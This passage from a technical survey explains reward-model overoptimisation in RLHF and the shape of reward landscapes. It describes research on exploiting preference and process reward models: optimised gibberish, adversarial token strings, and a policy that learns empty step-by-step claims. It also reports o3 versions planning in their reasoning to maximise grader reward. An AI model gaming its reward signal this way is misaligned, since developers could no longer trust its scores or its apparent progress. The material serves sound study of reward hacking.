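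They tested only best-of-n and a direct reweighting of sampled answers, not policy training. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve and to overoptimise, so a KL budget measured with best-of-n would probably stop a reinforcement learning run too early.

### Checking against people and held-out comparisons

A gold model of the same kind as the proxy may share some of its errors, and its only information about what people want comes from its training. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had earlier run a similar test with human judges in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They trained policies to summarise Reddit posts, using a range of KL penalties so that some policies moved much further than others. Labellers then compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the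 summaries, but with heavier optimisation the labellers' ratings fell, and eventually the preference model's scores became negatively correlated with human preferences.

The worst summaries are easy to recognise as bad. For a post whose reference summary said that the writer was 28 and wanted to learn gymnastics, an over-optimised policy wrote "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby", followed by question marks, misspellings, an insult and a plea for help. The policy used nearly the same template for posts about a broken fridge and a secretive girlfriend.

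Researchers can measure some of a preference model's biases without training a policy. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to improve summaries with small edits. When the edits made a summary shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter preference model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. Training a policy against that model therefore tends to favour longer summaries, and the researchers estimated that length accounted for about 5 percentage points of their policies' advantage over the reference summaries.

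*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) uses a check that needs no new labels. The researchers split their comparisons in half and trained a separate preference model on each half. They then trained the policy against one model and used the other only to score it. The two scores agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples, after which the first model's scores became higher than the second's. Because each preference model has an arbitrary zero point, exploitation shows up as a change in the gap between the scores. Across sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, larger preference models were harder to exploit than smaller ones.

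The second model can reveal the first model's errors only if it does not share them. If annotators in both halves tended to reward a confident tone, both models would learn to reward it, and the scores would rise together. Bai and colleagues acknowledge this, and one of their examples suggests how it could happen. For a question about how US presidential elections work, the preference models strongly preferred a fluent explanation with wrong numbers of electors to an admission of not knowing. The models were also less accurate at telling which of two answers was better when both had high scores, as most answers from a successful policy do.

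The policy's scores also suggested that it was over-optimised on harmful requests but could still improve on ordinary ones. Its scores on harmful requests had reached the upper end of the range in the preference model's training data, while its scores on ordinary requests were well within that range. Earlier in the project, many policies had answered any remotely sensitive question by recommending therapy or professional help. An average over all prompts would have hidden the difference between the two kinds of request.

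### Nonsense that outscores good answers

All of these tests start from a policy that writes sensible text. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) instead looked for the worst text that a preference model would accept. The researchers trained a language model to raise the score of text that a fixed scrambling step had turned into nonsense. The search used only the preference model's scores, not its internals. For each of 100 prompts, the researchers compared eight pieces of nonsense with an answer from GPT-5.

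| Preference model | Nonsense that outscored GPT-5's answer, first and second scrambling method | Random text that did so |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, based on Llama (8 billion parameters) | 97.6% and 100% | 0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, based on Qwen (8 billion parameters) | 97.9% and 92.9% | 1% |

The Llama-based model had ranked first on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that tests how well preference models pick out the better answer. It gave GPT-5's answers an average of 17.5 and the nonsense up to 43.8. Random strings averaged −3.4, so unfamiliar text alone does not explain the high scores. Optimisation had found particular patterns that the model scored highly, and the scores could vary oddly with length. In one set of responses, the score stayed below GPT-5's average for the first 1,792 tokens (words or fragments of words), then the last 256 raised it from about 7 to over 30.

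This shows that high accuracy on ordinary answers puts no useful limit on errors elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about a normal training run, because Zhang and colleagues used no KL penalty and their scrambling step let the search reach text that a policy would almost never write. Suppose a reference policy gives each of the 2,048 tokens a probability of one in 100,000. A policy that always wrote this text would have a KL divergence of about 23,600. With β = 0.1, the penalty would be 2,360 points, compared with a gain of about 26. But Bai and colleagues used a coefficient of only 0.001, which would make the penalty about 24, slightly less than the gain. Repetitive nonsense would incur an even smaller penalty, since a language model soon learns to predict the repeats. With a weak penalty, the main protection is that the policy is unlikely to come across such text.

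### Process reward models

Process reward models score each step of a solution instead of only the whole answer, which should in principle make it harder to get credit for bad reasoning. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) ran increasingly demanding tests on three open models for mathematics, two from the Skywork family and one from the Qwen family.

The researchers first edited existing solutions. Rewording a solution or changing its length moved most scores by less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, as it should. Errors should have lowered the scores sharply, but only sometimes did. Inserting a false assumption lowered the Qwen model's score by 0.78 on average, though many corrupted solutions kept high scores. It lowered the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model's score by only 0.15. Changing the numbers in the question but not the solution lowered Qwen's score by 0.85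 on average and Skywork's by 0.45.

Next, they optimised short strings of tokens directly, using the model's gradients, and added them to flawed solutions. On the smaller Skywork model, a string of 100 tokens raised the average score from 0.24 to 0.95. The same string raised scores from 0.31 to 0.92 on problems from the following year's competition, so it was exploiting something general in how that model scores solutions. The high-scoring region around it was 2.2 times as large as the one around random strings, so small changes did not necessarily break it. On the larger Skywork model, the best string added only 0.07 on new problems, and on the Qwen model the search failed. Each figure comes from just eight solutions.

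Finally, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on competition problems with GRPO, using a process reward model as the only reward. With the smaller Skywork model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With the Qwen model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write only that it would solve the problem step by step. The Qwen model scores a solution by its worst step, and this sentence contains no mistake, so attempting the problem could not raise the reward.

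The Qwen model had resisted direct optimisation, yet ordinary reinforcement learning exploited it more completely than it exploited the Skywork model. A failed search for adversarial text is therefore weak evidence that a preference model is safe to train against. The search added text to existing solutions, while the policy could leave the solution out. The comparison also suggests that a trial run with a small policy, on problems with known answers, may reveal more than such a search.

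To see what the policy had learned from the Skywork model, Tiwari and colleagues reworded its solutions while keeping the mathematics the same. The average reward fell from 0.64 to 0.47, compared with 0.25 for the untrained policy. They conclude that style accounted for 43% of the gain. The other 57% can hardly reflect better reasoning, since almost all the answers were wrong. The problems were very difficult for such a small policy. A policy that could solve more of them might have found correct solutions that earned as much reward as bluster, so these results may overstate the risk for stronger policies on easier problems.

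The gibberish and process-reward studies tested only models that output numbers. Judges that reason in words may have different weaknesses, but policies can exploit these judges too, as happened in Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric experiments.

### Policies that aim at the grader

In the experiments so far, policies could find exploits by trial and error. Gao and colleagues expected their curves to break down for policies that could deliberately manipulate the preference model, which theirs could not. A policy that works out what the preference model rewards can try an exploit on purpose, even one that random sampling would almost never produce.

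How easily a policy exploits a preference model is difficult to measure. According to Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a model that pursues the grader's approval behaves exactly like one that pursues the intended goal whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separated the two by changing what models believed. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned each version on invented documents stating that its grader preferred one behaviour while users or developers preferred another, and recorded whose preference it followed. Versions from later in training followed the grader's preference more often.

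A simpler form of the test, in which the researchers stated the preferences in the prompt, did not show this trend. The earlier of two versions often followed the grader more than the later one. Of five other tests of this kind, two showed more reward-seeking in the earlier version, two showed more in the later one, and one was a tie. Both versions sometimes planned explicitly in their written reasoning how to maximise the grader's reward. The evidence that such behaviour exists is therefore stronger than the evidence that it grows with training. The evidence also comes from a single run of one model.

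### Why preference models have exploitable errors

One explanation is that training leaves gaps where the comparisons don't determine the scores. Scores there depend on accidents such as the initial parameters, the order of the data and which pairs annotators saw. Research on classifiers shows that random tests can miss such gaps. In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3, in many dimensions. After training on a million examples, it made no errors on 10 million random test points. Yet its learned boundary was in the wrong place along most directions, and a search could still find points that it misclassified.

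The other explanation is that models learn features that predict the labels but are fragile. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues altered images slightly so that a classifier mistook them for something else, then trained a new classifier on those images with the mistaken labels. The new classifier did well on ordinary images with correct labels, so the alterations must have carried real information about the categories. Length may be a similar feature for preference models. Longer summaries often cover more, so rewarding length helps a model predict people's choices until a policy writes longer summaries that don't cover more.

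Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that scoring compresses many human aims, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, into a single number, so a valid proof and a fabricated one can get the same score. They add that a policy and its evaluator may come to share blind spots as they adapt to each other. Compression explains why a preference model might fail to tell two answers apart. But a single number could still rank a good answer above nonsense, so for nonsense to score far higher, the model must also extrapolate wrongly.

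Researchers can test the two explanations by trying an exploit for one preference model on another. If exploits rely on accidental gaps, most should fail on the second model, because separately trained models should have different gaps. If they rely on fragile features, they should often carry over, because those features come from the task and the labels. In image classification, exploits frequently carry over and often lead different networks to the same wrong category, which favours the fragile-feature explanation.

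The evidence is mixed on whether different preference models share the same errors. Bai and colleagues trained two models on separate halves of their data, and where the scores diverged, some of the errors must have been specific to one half. Adv-RM, a method that searches for answers on which preference models disagree, relies on errors that the models don't share. The Skywork and Qwen process reward models also failed differently, one rewarding elaborate but wrong solutions and the other empty ones. Part of that difference, however, comes from their training targets, which were the chance of eventual success for one model and the first wrong step for the other. But several research groups have found a bias toward longer answers in different preference models, as the shared-feature explanation would predict.

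The nonsense that Zhang and colleagues found looked different for each target model, but they ran a separate search against each one and did not report trying one model's nonsense on the other. Even that test would be hard to interpret. An exploit could work on both preference models because they were built on the same pretrained network and share an accidental gap, or it could work on only one because the two learned the same fragile feature but weight it very differently. The test would be most informative if the second model had a different pretrained network and different annotators.

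Additional comparisons that cover an accidental gap should close it, and averaging several independently trained models should shrink it. Neither will do much about a feature that predicts people's choices throughout the data. To correct that, developers need comparisons in which the worse answer has the feature, such as long answers that are worse than short ones. One way to get them is adversarial retraining, which adds a model's known exploits to its training data with correct labels.

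## Why the reward landscape can be rough, flat or moving

A preference model's errors determine which answers training favours. Whether gradient steps reach those answers, and how quickly, depends on the shape of the reward landscape. The landscape is flat where small changes to the policy hardly change its expected score, and rough where they change it abruptly or erratically. It moves if the preference model changes during training, because the same policy then gets a different score. Any of these can make a training curve stall or jump, but each needs a different remedy.

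### Jagged scores, smooth landscape

Scores can be very uneven. One added word may sharply lower a preference model's score, and a checker for mathematical answers gives only 0 or 1. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes such a binary reward as two flat plateaus with a cliff between them. The score does jump this way from one answer to another, but training changes the policy, and the policy's expected score has no such jump.

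To see why, take one prompt with finitely many possible answers, as is always the case with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum length. The policy gives each answer y a number θ(y), called its logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

π(y) = e^θ(y) / Σ e^θ(z), where the sum runs over all answers z

The expected score is J = Σ π(y) · r(y). The scores r(y) are constants here, and only the probabilities depend on the logits. Differentiating gives

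∂J/∂θ(y) = π(y) · (r(y) − J)

so an answer's logit rises if the answer scores above the policy's average, at a rate proportional to its probability.

When all the logits move together along a direction v of length 1, the curvature of J is its second derivative along v. This equals the average of (r − J) · (v − v̄)² under the policy, where v̄ is the average of v. If scores lie between 0 and 1, r − J is at most 1 in size. The entries of v are at most √2 apart, so their variance is at most ½. The second derivative is therefore at most ½ in size, no matter how jagged the scores are or how many answers there are. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proves a looser bound of 5/2. Either bound means the slope changes gradually, so a small enough step along the exact gradient cannot lower J.

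A smooth reward landscape can still be hard to climb. Mei and colleagues also show that J is not concave, so the usual guarantees for climbing a single rounded hill don't apply. And the bound applies to logits, while developers train a network's parameters, each of which affects many logits. When logits are a linear function of shared features, the bound in *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) grows with the largest eigenvalue of a matrix built from those features. For decisions made in sequence, *Beyond Stationarity* (2023) gives a bound at each decision that grows with the number of decisions remaining. A language model's landscape can thus be smooth and still so steep in places that one training step crosses what looks like a cliff.

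The argument also holds only if the policy samples its answers. If it always gives its most probable answer, a small change in the logits has no effect until a different answer becomes the most probable, and then the score jumps. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, measured how common the flat stretches are. They studied evolution strategies, which change all of a model's weights at random and compare the scores of the altered models. Before any training, they made pairs of altered Qwen2.5 models by changing the weights in opposite directions, then counted each model's correct answers to a batch of school mathematics problems. The two counts tied in 12.5% to 49.5% of cases, with more ties in smaller batches.

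In image generators, pixels are continuous, so developers can pass gradients from the preference model straight into the image. The steepness of the score then matters. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) links reward hacking to sharp regions, where tiny changes to an image raise its score without improving it. The policy-gradient method for text never uses the slope of the score, so it avoids this problem, but a policy can still exploit an isolated high score once it samples an answer that has one.

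### Flat because the good answer is rare

Suppose one answer scores 1, all others score 0, and the policy produces that answer once in a million samples. The gradient of the expected score with respect to that answer's logit is 0.000001 × (1 − 0.000001), or about 0.000001. The landscape around the policy is therefore almost flat, even though the policy could improve its expected score a millionfold.

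Suppose also that the remaining probability is spread over so many answers that their logits barely move. With exact gradients and a learning rate of 1, the reciprocal of the good answer's probability, 1/p, falls by about one per step. After 500,000 steps, p is still only two in a million. It takes about 999,900 steps to reach 1%, and then only about 120 more to reach 90%. The training curve shows a long plateau and then a sudden rise, although the function is smooth everywhere.

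With sampled answers, the policy gets no signal until the good answer appears. If the good answer appears once in a GRPO group of eight, its multiplier is √7, or about 2.6, and a single update can raise its probability far more than thousands of exact steps would. The timing of the rise therefore depends largely on chance.

The same arithmetic applies to exploits, so a plateau can delay an exploit as well as an improvement. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified policy trained with exact gradients. It proves that if the proxy reward is wrong only about answers that are sufficiently improbable at the start, training on it gives nearly the same policy as training on the true reward. But the guarantee covers a fixed period, and the initial probability it allows shrinks exponentially as that period gets longer. If the good answer in the example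 above had been an exploit, it would have looked harmless for 99.9% of the run.

### Flat because the scores barely differ

A landscape can also be flat when no answer is especially rare. By the formula above, the squared length of the gradient is the sum of π(y)² · (r(y) − J)². Since π(y)² ≤ π(y), this sum is at most the variance of the policy's scores. So if the answers the policy usually writes get nearly equal scores, the gradient is small, whether those answers are excellent or poor.

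Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, extend this to policies that write token by token. For each prompt, they prove

length of gradient ≤ 6 · L · γ · (standard deviation of the score)^(2/3)

where L is the length of the answer and γ measures how strongly the parameters affect the logits. If the standard deviation falls by a factor of 1,000, the bound falls by a factor of 100. In three of seven text-generation datasets, they found many prompts on which GPT-2 or a similarly old model, T5, got low scores with almost no variation. Reinforcement learning improved these prompts much less than the others.

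Adam, the usual optimiser, doesn't solve the problem because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so prompts with little variation still contribute almost nothing compared with the rest. Razin, Zhou and colleagues also found higher learning rates, higher sampling temperatures and a bonus for randomness inadequate. Fine-tuning on written answers first did help. On some datasets, using 1% of the prompts for this step gave 96% of the reward obtained by using all of them. In his slides *Understanding and Overcoming Pitfalls in Language Model Alignment*, Razin describes the benefit as a less flat starting point.

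The spread of scores also depends on the preference model. Even a model that ranks every pair of answers correctly, and so has perfect accuracy, can give them nearly equal scores. Suppose a policy writes three answers equally often, with true rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1. One preference model scores them 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502, all in the right order. Another scores them 0, 1 and 0.9, with the top two in the wrong order. Training against the second model initially raises the best answer's logit about 270 times as fast as training against the first. The second model gives a better policy after limited training, but after unlimited training its policy always writes the second-best answer, while the first model's policy always writes the best.

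Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the time needed to raise the expected reward, whether true or proxy, by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3). Here V is the variance of the preference model's scores under the starting policy, averaged over prompts. If V is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is 10 times longer. They also prove that for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate preference model is arbitrarily slower at raising the true reward than some model that ranks almost every pair wrongly. This second result concerns extreme, constructed cases and does not mean that accurate models tend to be bad teachers.

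Their experiments used a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, with a gold preference model as the true reward. They trained five preference models, varying the share of training comparisons that used the policy's own answers. They also made a compressed version of the gold model, which kept every ranking but shrank the differences between scores. The table shows four of the models they trained policies against, and the gold model. All scores are on the same scale.

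| Preference model | Variance of scores | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold model, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed gold model raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate models. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, the uncompressed gold model also raised it less than a learned model did. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance of scores and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of preference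 models, and the negative one is largely due to the compressed model, which the researchers built to be accurate and flat.

High variance can also be harmful when the preference model is inaccurate. *MMR1* (2025) proves that the expected improvement in proxy reward per step is at least proportional to the variance of a prompt's scores. When Razin, Wang and colleagues tried four public preference models, the one with the highest variance for every starting policy also gave the largest gains in proxy reward, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise to match. In longer runs with learned preference models, the true reward levelled off sooner than with the gold model and sometimes fell.

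Multiplying all scores by a constant increases their variance, but it also multiplies the sampling noise in the gradient, and it did not help in preliminary tests. GRPO makes a similar correction automatically when it divides by the standard deviation. Compressing every score by the same factor therefore hardly changes its updates, and the slowdown in the theorem may not appear in the same form. But magnifying small differences can be harmful, as Cho and Han found with evolution strategies. When they estimated each update from two pairs of altered models and normalised the differences in score, accuracy collapsed toward zero for all three sizes of Qwen2.5 on both tasks. Without normalisation, updates shrank along with the differences, and no run collapsed.

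### Stalling at a mediocre answer

A plateau can also form partway through a run. Suppose the policy writes the best answer 0.1% of the time and a mediocre one 10% of the time. The best answer scores 1, the mediocre one scores 0.8, and everything else scores −1. The average score is about −0.82, so both answers are well above average. But the gradient on each answer's logit is proportional to that answer's probability, so the mediocre answer's logit rises 89 times as fast. Soon the policy writes almost nothing else, its average score is close to 0.8, and the best answer is rarer than it was at the start.

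Shang and colleagues prove that such a delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start. A preference model that wrongly scored the mediocre answer low would avoid the delay, so some errors help. Errors about answers that score below the policy's average are mostly harmless, because training moves away from those answers anyway.

Experiments by Shang and colleagues complicate the advice in *What Broke & Why*, which recommends graded rewards because they provide a slope where a binary reward may not. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on prompts with two formatting requirements. When each requirement earned half the reward and one was much easier than the other, the model sometimes learned only the easy one. When it was rewarded only for meeting both at once, it could learn both. Either design worked when the requirements were about equally hard. In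 other cases only partial credit worked, so the better design depends on how often the model already meets both requirements before training.

The same reasoning suggests a better test of preference models. Shang and colleagues proposed ignoring a ranking error if the worse answer still scores below the policy's average. In most settings this measure predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did. But its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so the measure is a weak basis for choosing a preference model.

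### Kinks and jumps from best responses

In pessimistic training, the scores change with the policy instead of staying fixed, as we have assumed so far. The preference model gives each policy the lowest score that still fits the data. The policy's objective is then the minimum of many smooth functions, and it can have kinks where the lowest function changes.

In the earlier example, two preference models fit the data equally well, but one gives answer A a score of 1 and answer B a score of 0, and the other does the reverse. If the policy writes A with probability p, its worst-case score is min(p, 1 − p), which peaks at p = 0.5. The slope is +1 to the left of the peak and −1 to the right, so it doesn't shrink near the peak as it would on a rounded hill. If each step changes p by 0.1 times the slope, a policy that starts at p = 0.43 moves to 0.53, then back to 0.43, and keeps alternating without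 reaching 0.5, even though every gradient is exact.

Smaller steps make the zigzag narrower, and steps that shrink on a suitable schedule converge. A small change to the inner problem also gives convergence. Suppose the preference model is a weighted average of the two, with weight w on the first, and we add a penalty of ½(w − ½)² for unequal weights. For p between 0.25 and 0.75, the minimum over w is then ½ − ½(2p − 1)², which is a rounded hill. With the same step size, p now moves from 0.43 to 0.458, then to 0.475, and continues toward 0.5.

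Danskin's theorem gives the general rule. If a single preference model attains the minimum, the slope of the objective is the slope under that model, held fixed, so developers don't need to work out how the preference model's training would respond to the policy. If several models tie, the slope in any direction is the lowest of their slopes in that direction, which produces the kink. The zigzag affects a single learner on a kinked function, and it differs from the rotation that can occur when two learners both take gradient steps.

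An exact minimum of continuous functions has kinks but no jumps, at least when the set of preference models is closed and bounded. Jumps appear when the inner solution is only approximate. Suppose a search always finds a preference model within 0.02 of the minimum. At p = 0.49, the two models give 0.49 and 0.51, so the search could return either one. The value would be nearly right, but the slope might have the wrong sign. Training a neural network doesn't guarantee even this accuracy. At p = 0.3, a search that misses the worst model returns 0.7. If the next search finds that model, the value drops to 0.3 although the policy hasn't changed.

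Ordinary retraining can cause jumps even when the inner problem is solved exactly, because the preference model minimises its prediction error rather than the policy's score. At p = 0.43, the two models might fit the labels equally well but give the policy scores of 0.43 and 0.57. A few new labels could then make retraining switch from one model to the other, and the policy's score would jump by 0.14. Danskin's theorem doesn't apply here either, so Gauthier and colleagues needed an extra term for the leader's full gradient.

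### Fractal landscapes in control problems

Some landscapes are rough at every scale. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, studied deterministic policies that control physical systems, such as a simulated robot. The system runs forever, and a cost t steps in the future is weighted by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1. In a chaotic system, a small difference between two trajectories grows like e^(λt), where λ is the Lyapunov exponent.

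Change the policy's parameters by a small distance δ. The trajectories need about log(1/δ)/λ steps to become completely different. The costs after that point still make up a share γ^(log(1/δ)/λ) of the total, which equals δ raised to the power

α = −log(γ) / λ

When the Hölder exponent α is below 1, a parameter change of size δ is only guaranteed to change the objective by no more than a constant times δ^α. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.1, α is about 0.1. A parameter change of one in a million takes about 138 steps to alter the trajectory completely, and the remaining steps still account for a quarter of the objective. Making the change 1,000 times smaller only halves its possible effect, whereas on a smooth function it would reduce the effect by a factor of 1,000.

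A function with a kink still has a slope almost everywhere, but a fractal function may have no slope to estimate. The theorem only limits how rough the landscape can be. Wang and colleagues give examples that reach this limit, but note that a constant cost makes any system's landscape smooth. In their experiments, they estimated an exponent of about 0.43 for the acrobot, a chaotic two-link pendulum, with γ = 0.9. The landscape for an ordinary inverted pendulum looked smooth. They approximated the infinite sum by its first 1,000 terms. If the system's dynamics are differentiable, this finite sum is too, so their plots show extreme steepness rather than a true fractal.

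### Whether language models have rough landscapes

Extending this result to language models is an inference that the theorem itself does not support. A language model's answer has finitely many tokens, each from a finite vocabulary, and the policy normally samples them. Wang and colleagues note that objectives are smooth when there are finitely many states, or when the time horizon is finite and the dynamics are differentiable.

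Sampling also limits how steep the landscape can become. The gradient is the average of (r − J) times a sum of terms, one for each token. Each term averages zero given the text before it, so the variance of the sum is the sum of the variances. If the typical size of each term is at most G, the slope in any direction is at most G · √L times the standard deviation of the score, where L is the number of tokens. This bound does not grow exponentially with length; going from 100 tokens to 10,000 raises it by a factor of 10. The bound is weaker when G is large, as it can be at very low sampling temperatures, where the policy is close to deterministic.

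There seems to be no published measurement of how fast a language model's generated text diverges when its weights change slightly, which is the nearest equivalent of λ. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) slightly altered the numerical representation of a prompt and found that the generated texts diverged in jumps. That fits deterministic generation, where a small change has no effect on the text until it alters one token, after which everything that follows can differ. Their experiment changed prompts and followed single texts, so it is only indirect evidence about the reward landscape, which concerns how an average over many texts changes with the weights.

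*Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) studies feedback loops in which a small Qwen model receives a blend of possible tokens at each step instead of one chosen token. One loop had a measured Lyapunov exponent of 0.091 per step, close to the value in the example above, yet the most probable token kept following the same seven-token cycle. If a preference model had read only that text, its input would have contained no sign of the chaos, so an exponent for a model's internal states cannot simply replace λ in the formula.

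Two studies examined the reward landscape more directly, and both explained their results without assuming that it was rough. *Magistral* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the French company Mistral, plots the average reward over a plane of weights around a trained policy. Along one direction, reward and answer length rose together until the answers reached the length limits. This broad trend suggests that the landscape is not chaotic at that scale, although a plot of two directions could miss narrow features. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) models the reward around a policy as a slope, a downward curve and measurement noise. The model predicts that the improvement per update should rise and then level off as the researchers test more random changes to the weights, and this happened when they fine-tuned a language model on Sudoku. Averaging over random changes hides fine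 detail, so the result is only weak evidence about smaller scales.

An erratic training curve is weak evidence of a rough landscape, because large steps can make training erratic even on a smooth function. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, trained a small transformer by gradient descent on an ordinary loss. As the step size increased, training went from a regular two-step oscillation to an irregular one. Training did not diverge even though the curvature in several directions was 5% to 14% above the usual stability limit, which is 2 divided by the step size. Reinforcement learning adds sampling noise to these effects.

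### Moving because the preference model changes

The reward landscape changes when developers retrain the preference model, so a policy can move from near the top to near the bottom without changing itself. Suppose a policy writes an exploit 90% of the time and a good answer 10% of the time, and the preference model scores them 5 and 3. The average score is 4.8, and the gradient for the exploit's logit is 0.9 × (5 − 4.8) = 0.18. If retraining lowers the exploit's score to 1, the same policy's average score falls to 1.2, and the gradient becomes 0.9 × (1 − 1.2) = −0.18.

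The fall from 4.8 to 1.2 is an improvement here because the old score was wrong. Retraining can also move the arbitrary zero point of the scores, which shifts the curve without affecting the gradient. So the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward before retraining is not necessarily better than a later one with a lower reward.

How far the landscape moves depends on how much the scores change on answers the policy writes. If no score changes by more than ε, the expected score and its gradient with respect to the logits each change by at most ε. The gradient bound follows from the same inequality that links the gradient to the spread of scores. Small, frequent updates to the preference model therefore shift the landscape gradually, while full retraining can shift it a long way at once.

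Retraining can also make a flat landscape steeper. In Razin, Wang and colleagues' experiments, preference models trained only on the policy's own answers gave rewards with twice the variance of those from models trained only on the dataset's answers (0.630 against 0.314), and they were more accurate on the policy's answers. This is a reason to collect new comparisons from the current policy when progress stalls. But accuracy on the dataset's answers fell from 76.2% to 63.0%, so such a model may be a poor guide if the policy later starts writing answers like those.

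A policy can reach a flat region even when the preference model is frozen. Razin, Wang and colleagues prove that a preference model can train one starting policy quickly and another arbitrarily slowly, even if the two policies have the same expected true reward. In their construction, each preference model scores a single good answer highly, and each policy can realistically produce only one of those answers. Since the policy changes during training, the spread of scores measured at the start of a run may be out of date by the middle.

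### Finding the cause in a run

Sampling error is the first thing to rule out. If a policy passes a test half the time, an estimate from 1,000 answers has a standard error of about 0.016, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 0.022. A change of 0.02 between neighbouring checkpoints may therefore be only sampling error. Developers can then separate most of the other causes by holding one model fixed or by scoring the same answers twice.

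| What happens in the run | Check | Result that points to a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Reward stalls | Score a known good answer next to the policy's own | It scores much higher: the policy rarely or never writes it. It scores about the same: the preference model barely separates the answers |
| Reward stalls after early progress | Read the answers that now dominate | They are alike and mediocre, and better answers have become rarer |
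| Reward oscillates | Freeze the preference model and continue | The oscillation stops: it came from the preference model's responses |
| Reward still oscillates with the preference model frozen | Lower the learning rate | The oscillation shrinks or stops: the steps were too large |
| Reward jumps at a retraining | Score one fixed set of answers with the old and new preference models | The gaps between answers change: the landscape has moved. Every score shifts equally: only the zero point has changed |
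| Reward jumps by different amounts after similar retrainings | Retrain twice on the same data with different random seeds | The two models score the policy's answers differently: the data do not determine the preference model |

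## What noise does to the landscape, and when it misleads

Training only approximates a climb up the reward landscape, because the policy samples its answers, each minibatch contains only some of the prompts, and each update moves the parameters a finite distance instead of following the slope continuously. Researchers describe the effects of all three as smoothing, which sometimes carries a policy past narrow exploits. But noise lowers correct narrow peaks in the proxy reward as well as false ones, so it can also hide a good answer, and it does little against an exploit that covers a wide region.

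### Three effects with one name

The expected proxy reward is already an average over the answers the policy might write. This averaging is part of the objective, so it would remain even with exact gradients and infinitely small steps.

Minibatch noise, the random error in each gradient estimate, scatters the parameters slightly at every step, which has roughly the same effect as averaging the objective over nearby parameters. The slope also changes during each step, but gradient descent uses only the slope at the start, so it behaves as if the objective included a small penalty on steepness.

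| Effect | What it acts on | What sets its size | When it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output averaging | Scores of the answers the policy might write | Randomness of the policy | The policy always writes the same answer |
| Minibatch noise | Expected score at nearby parameters | Step size times the error in the gradient | Very large batches or very small steps |
| Finite-step penalty | Slope at the current parameters | Step size | Very small steps |

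Output averaging and minibatch noise are easy to confuse because every sampled answer contributes to both. Sampling 64 answers per prompt instead of 8 reduces the sampling error by a factor of about 2.8 but doesn't change the objective, which is an average over the policy's outputs. Raising the policy's sampling temperature does change that average.

### Minibatch noise as an average over nearby parameters

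Kleinberg, Li and Yuan (2018), in *An Alternative View*, show why SGD can pass over narrow dips in a loss. Let f be the loss, which for a policy is minus the expected proxy reward. With step size η, SGD moves from x_t to

x_{t+1} = x_t − η(∇f(x_t) + ω_t)

where ω_t is the minibatch error, which averages zero. Let y_t = x_t − η∇f(x_t) be the point that an exact step would have reached. Then x_{t+1} = y_t − ηω_t, and the next exact step would reach

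y_{t+1} = y_t − ηω_t − η∇f(y_t − ηω_t)

Averaging over the error removes the middle term:

E[y_{t+1}] = y_t − η∇g(y_t), where g(y) = E[f(y − ηω_t)]

On average, y moves by gradient descent on g, the loss averaged over a cloud of points around y. This averaging nearly removes dips much narrower than the cloud but preserves wide ones. The algebra is exact for the average of one step, but the actual path also jitters around that average, and the cloud changes shape as the parameters move because the gradient error depends on them.

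To prove convergence, Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the slope of the smoothed loss g leads toward some target from every point. SGD then gets close to the target and stays there with a probability of at least one half. Let L be the largest curvature of the original loss and c be how strongly the slope of g points toward the target. Even with the best step size, the theorem guarantees only that y's distance from the target is at most about 4.5 · L/c times the largest displacement that noise can cause in one step. Jagged losses have a large L, which makes this bound loose. If L is ten times c, for example, the bound is 45 such displacements.

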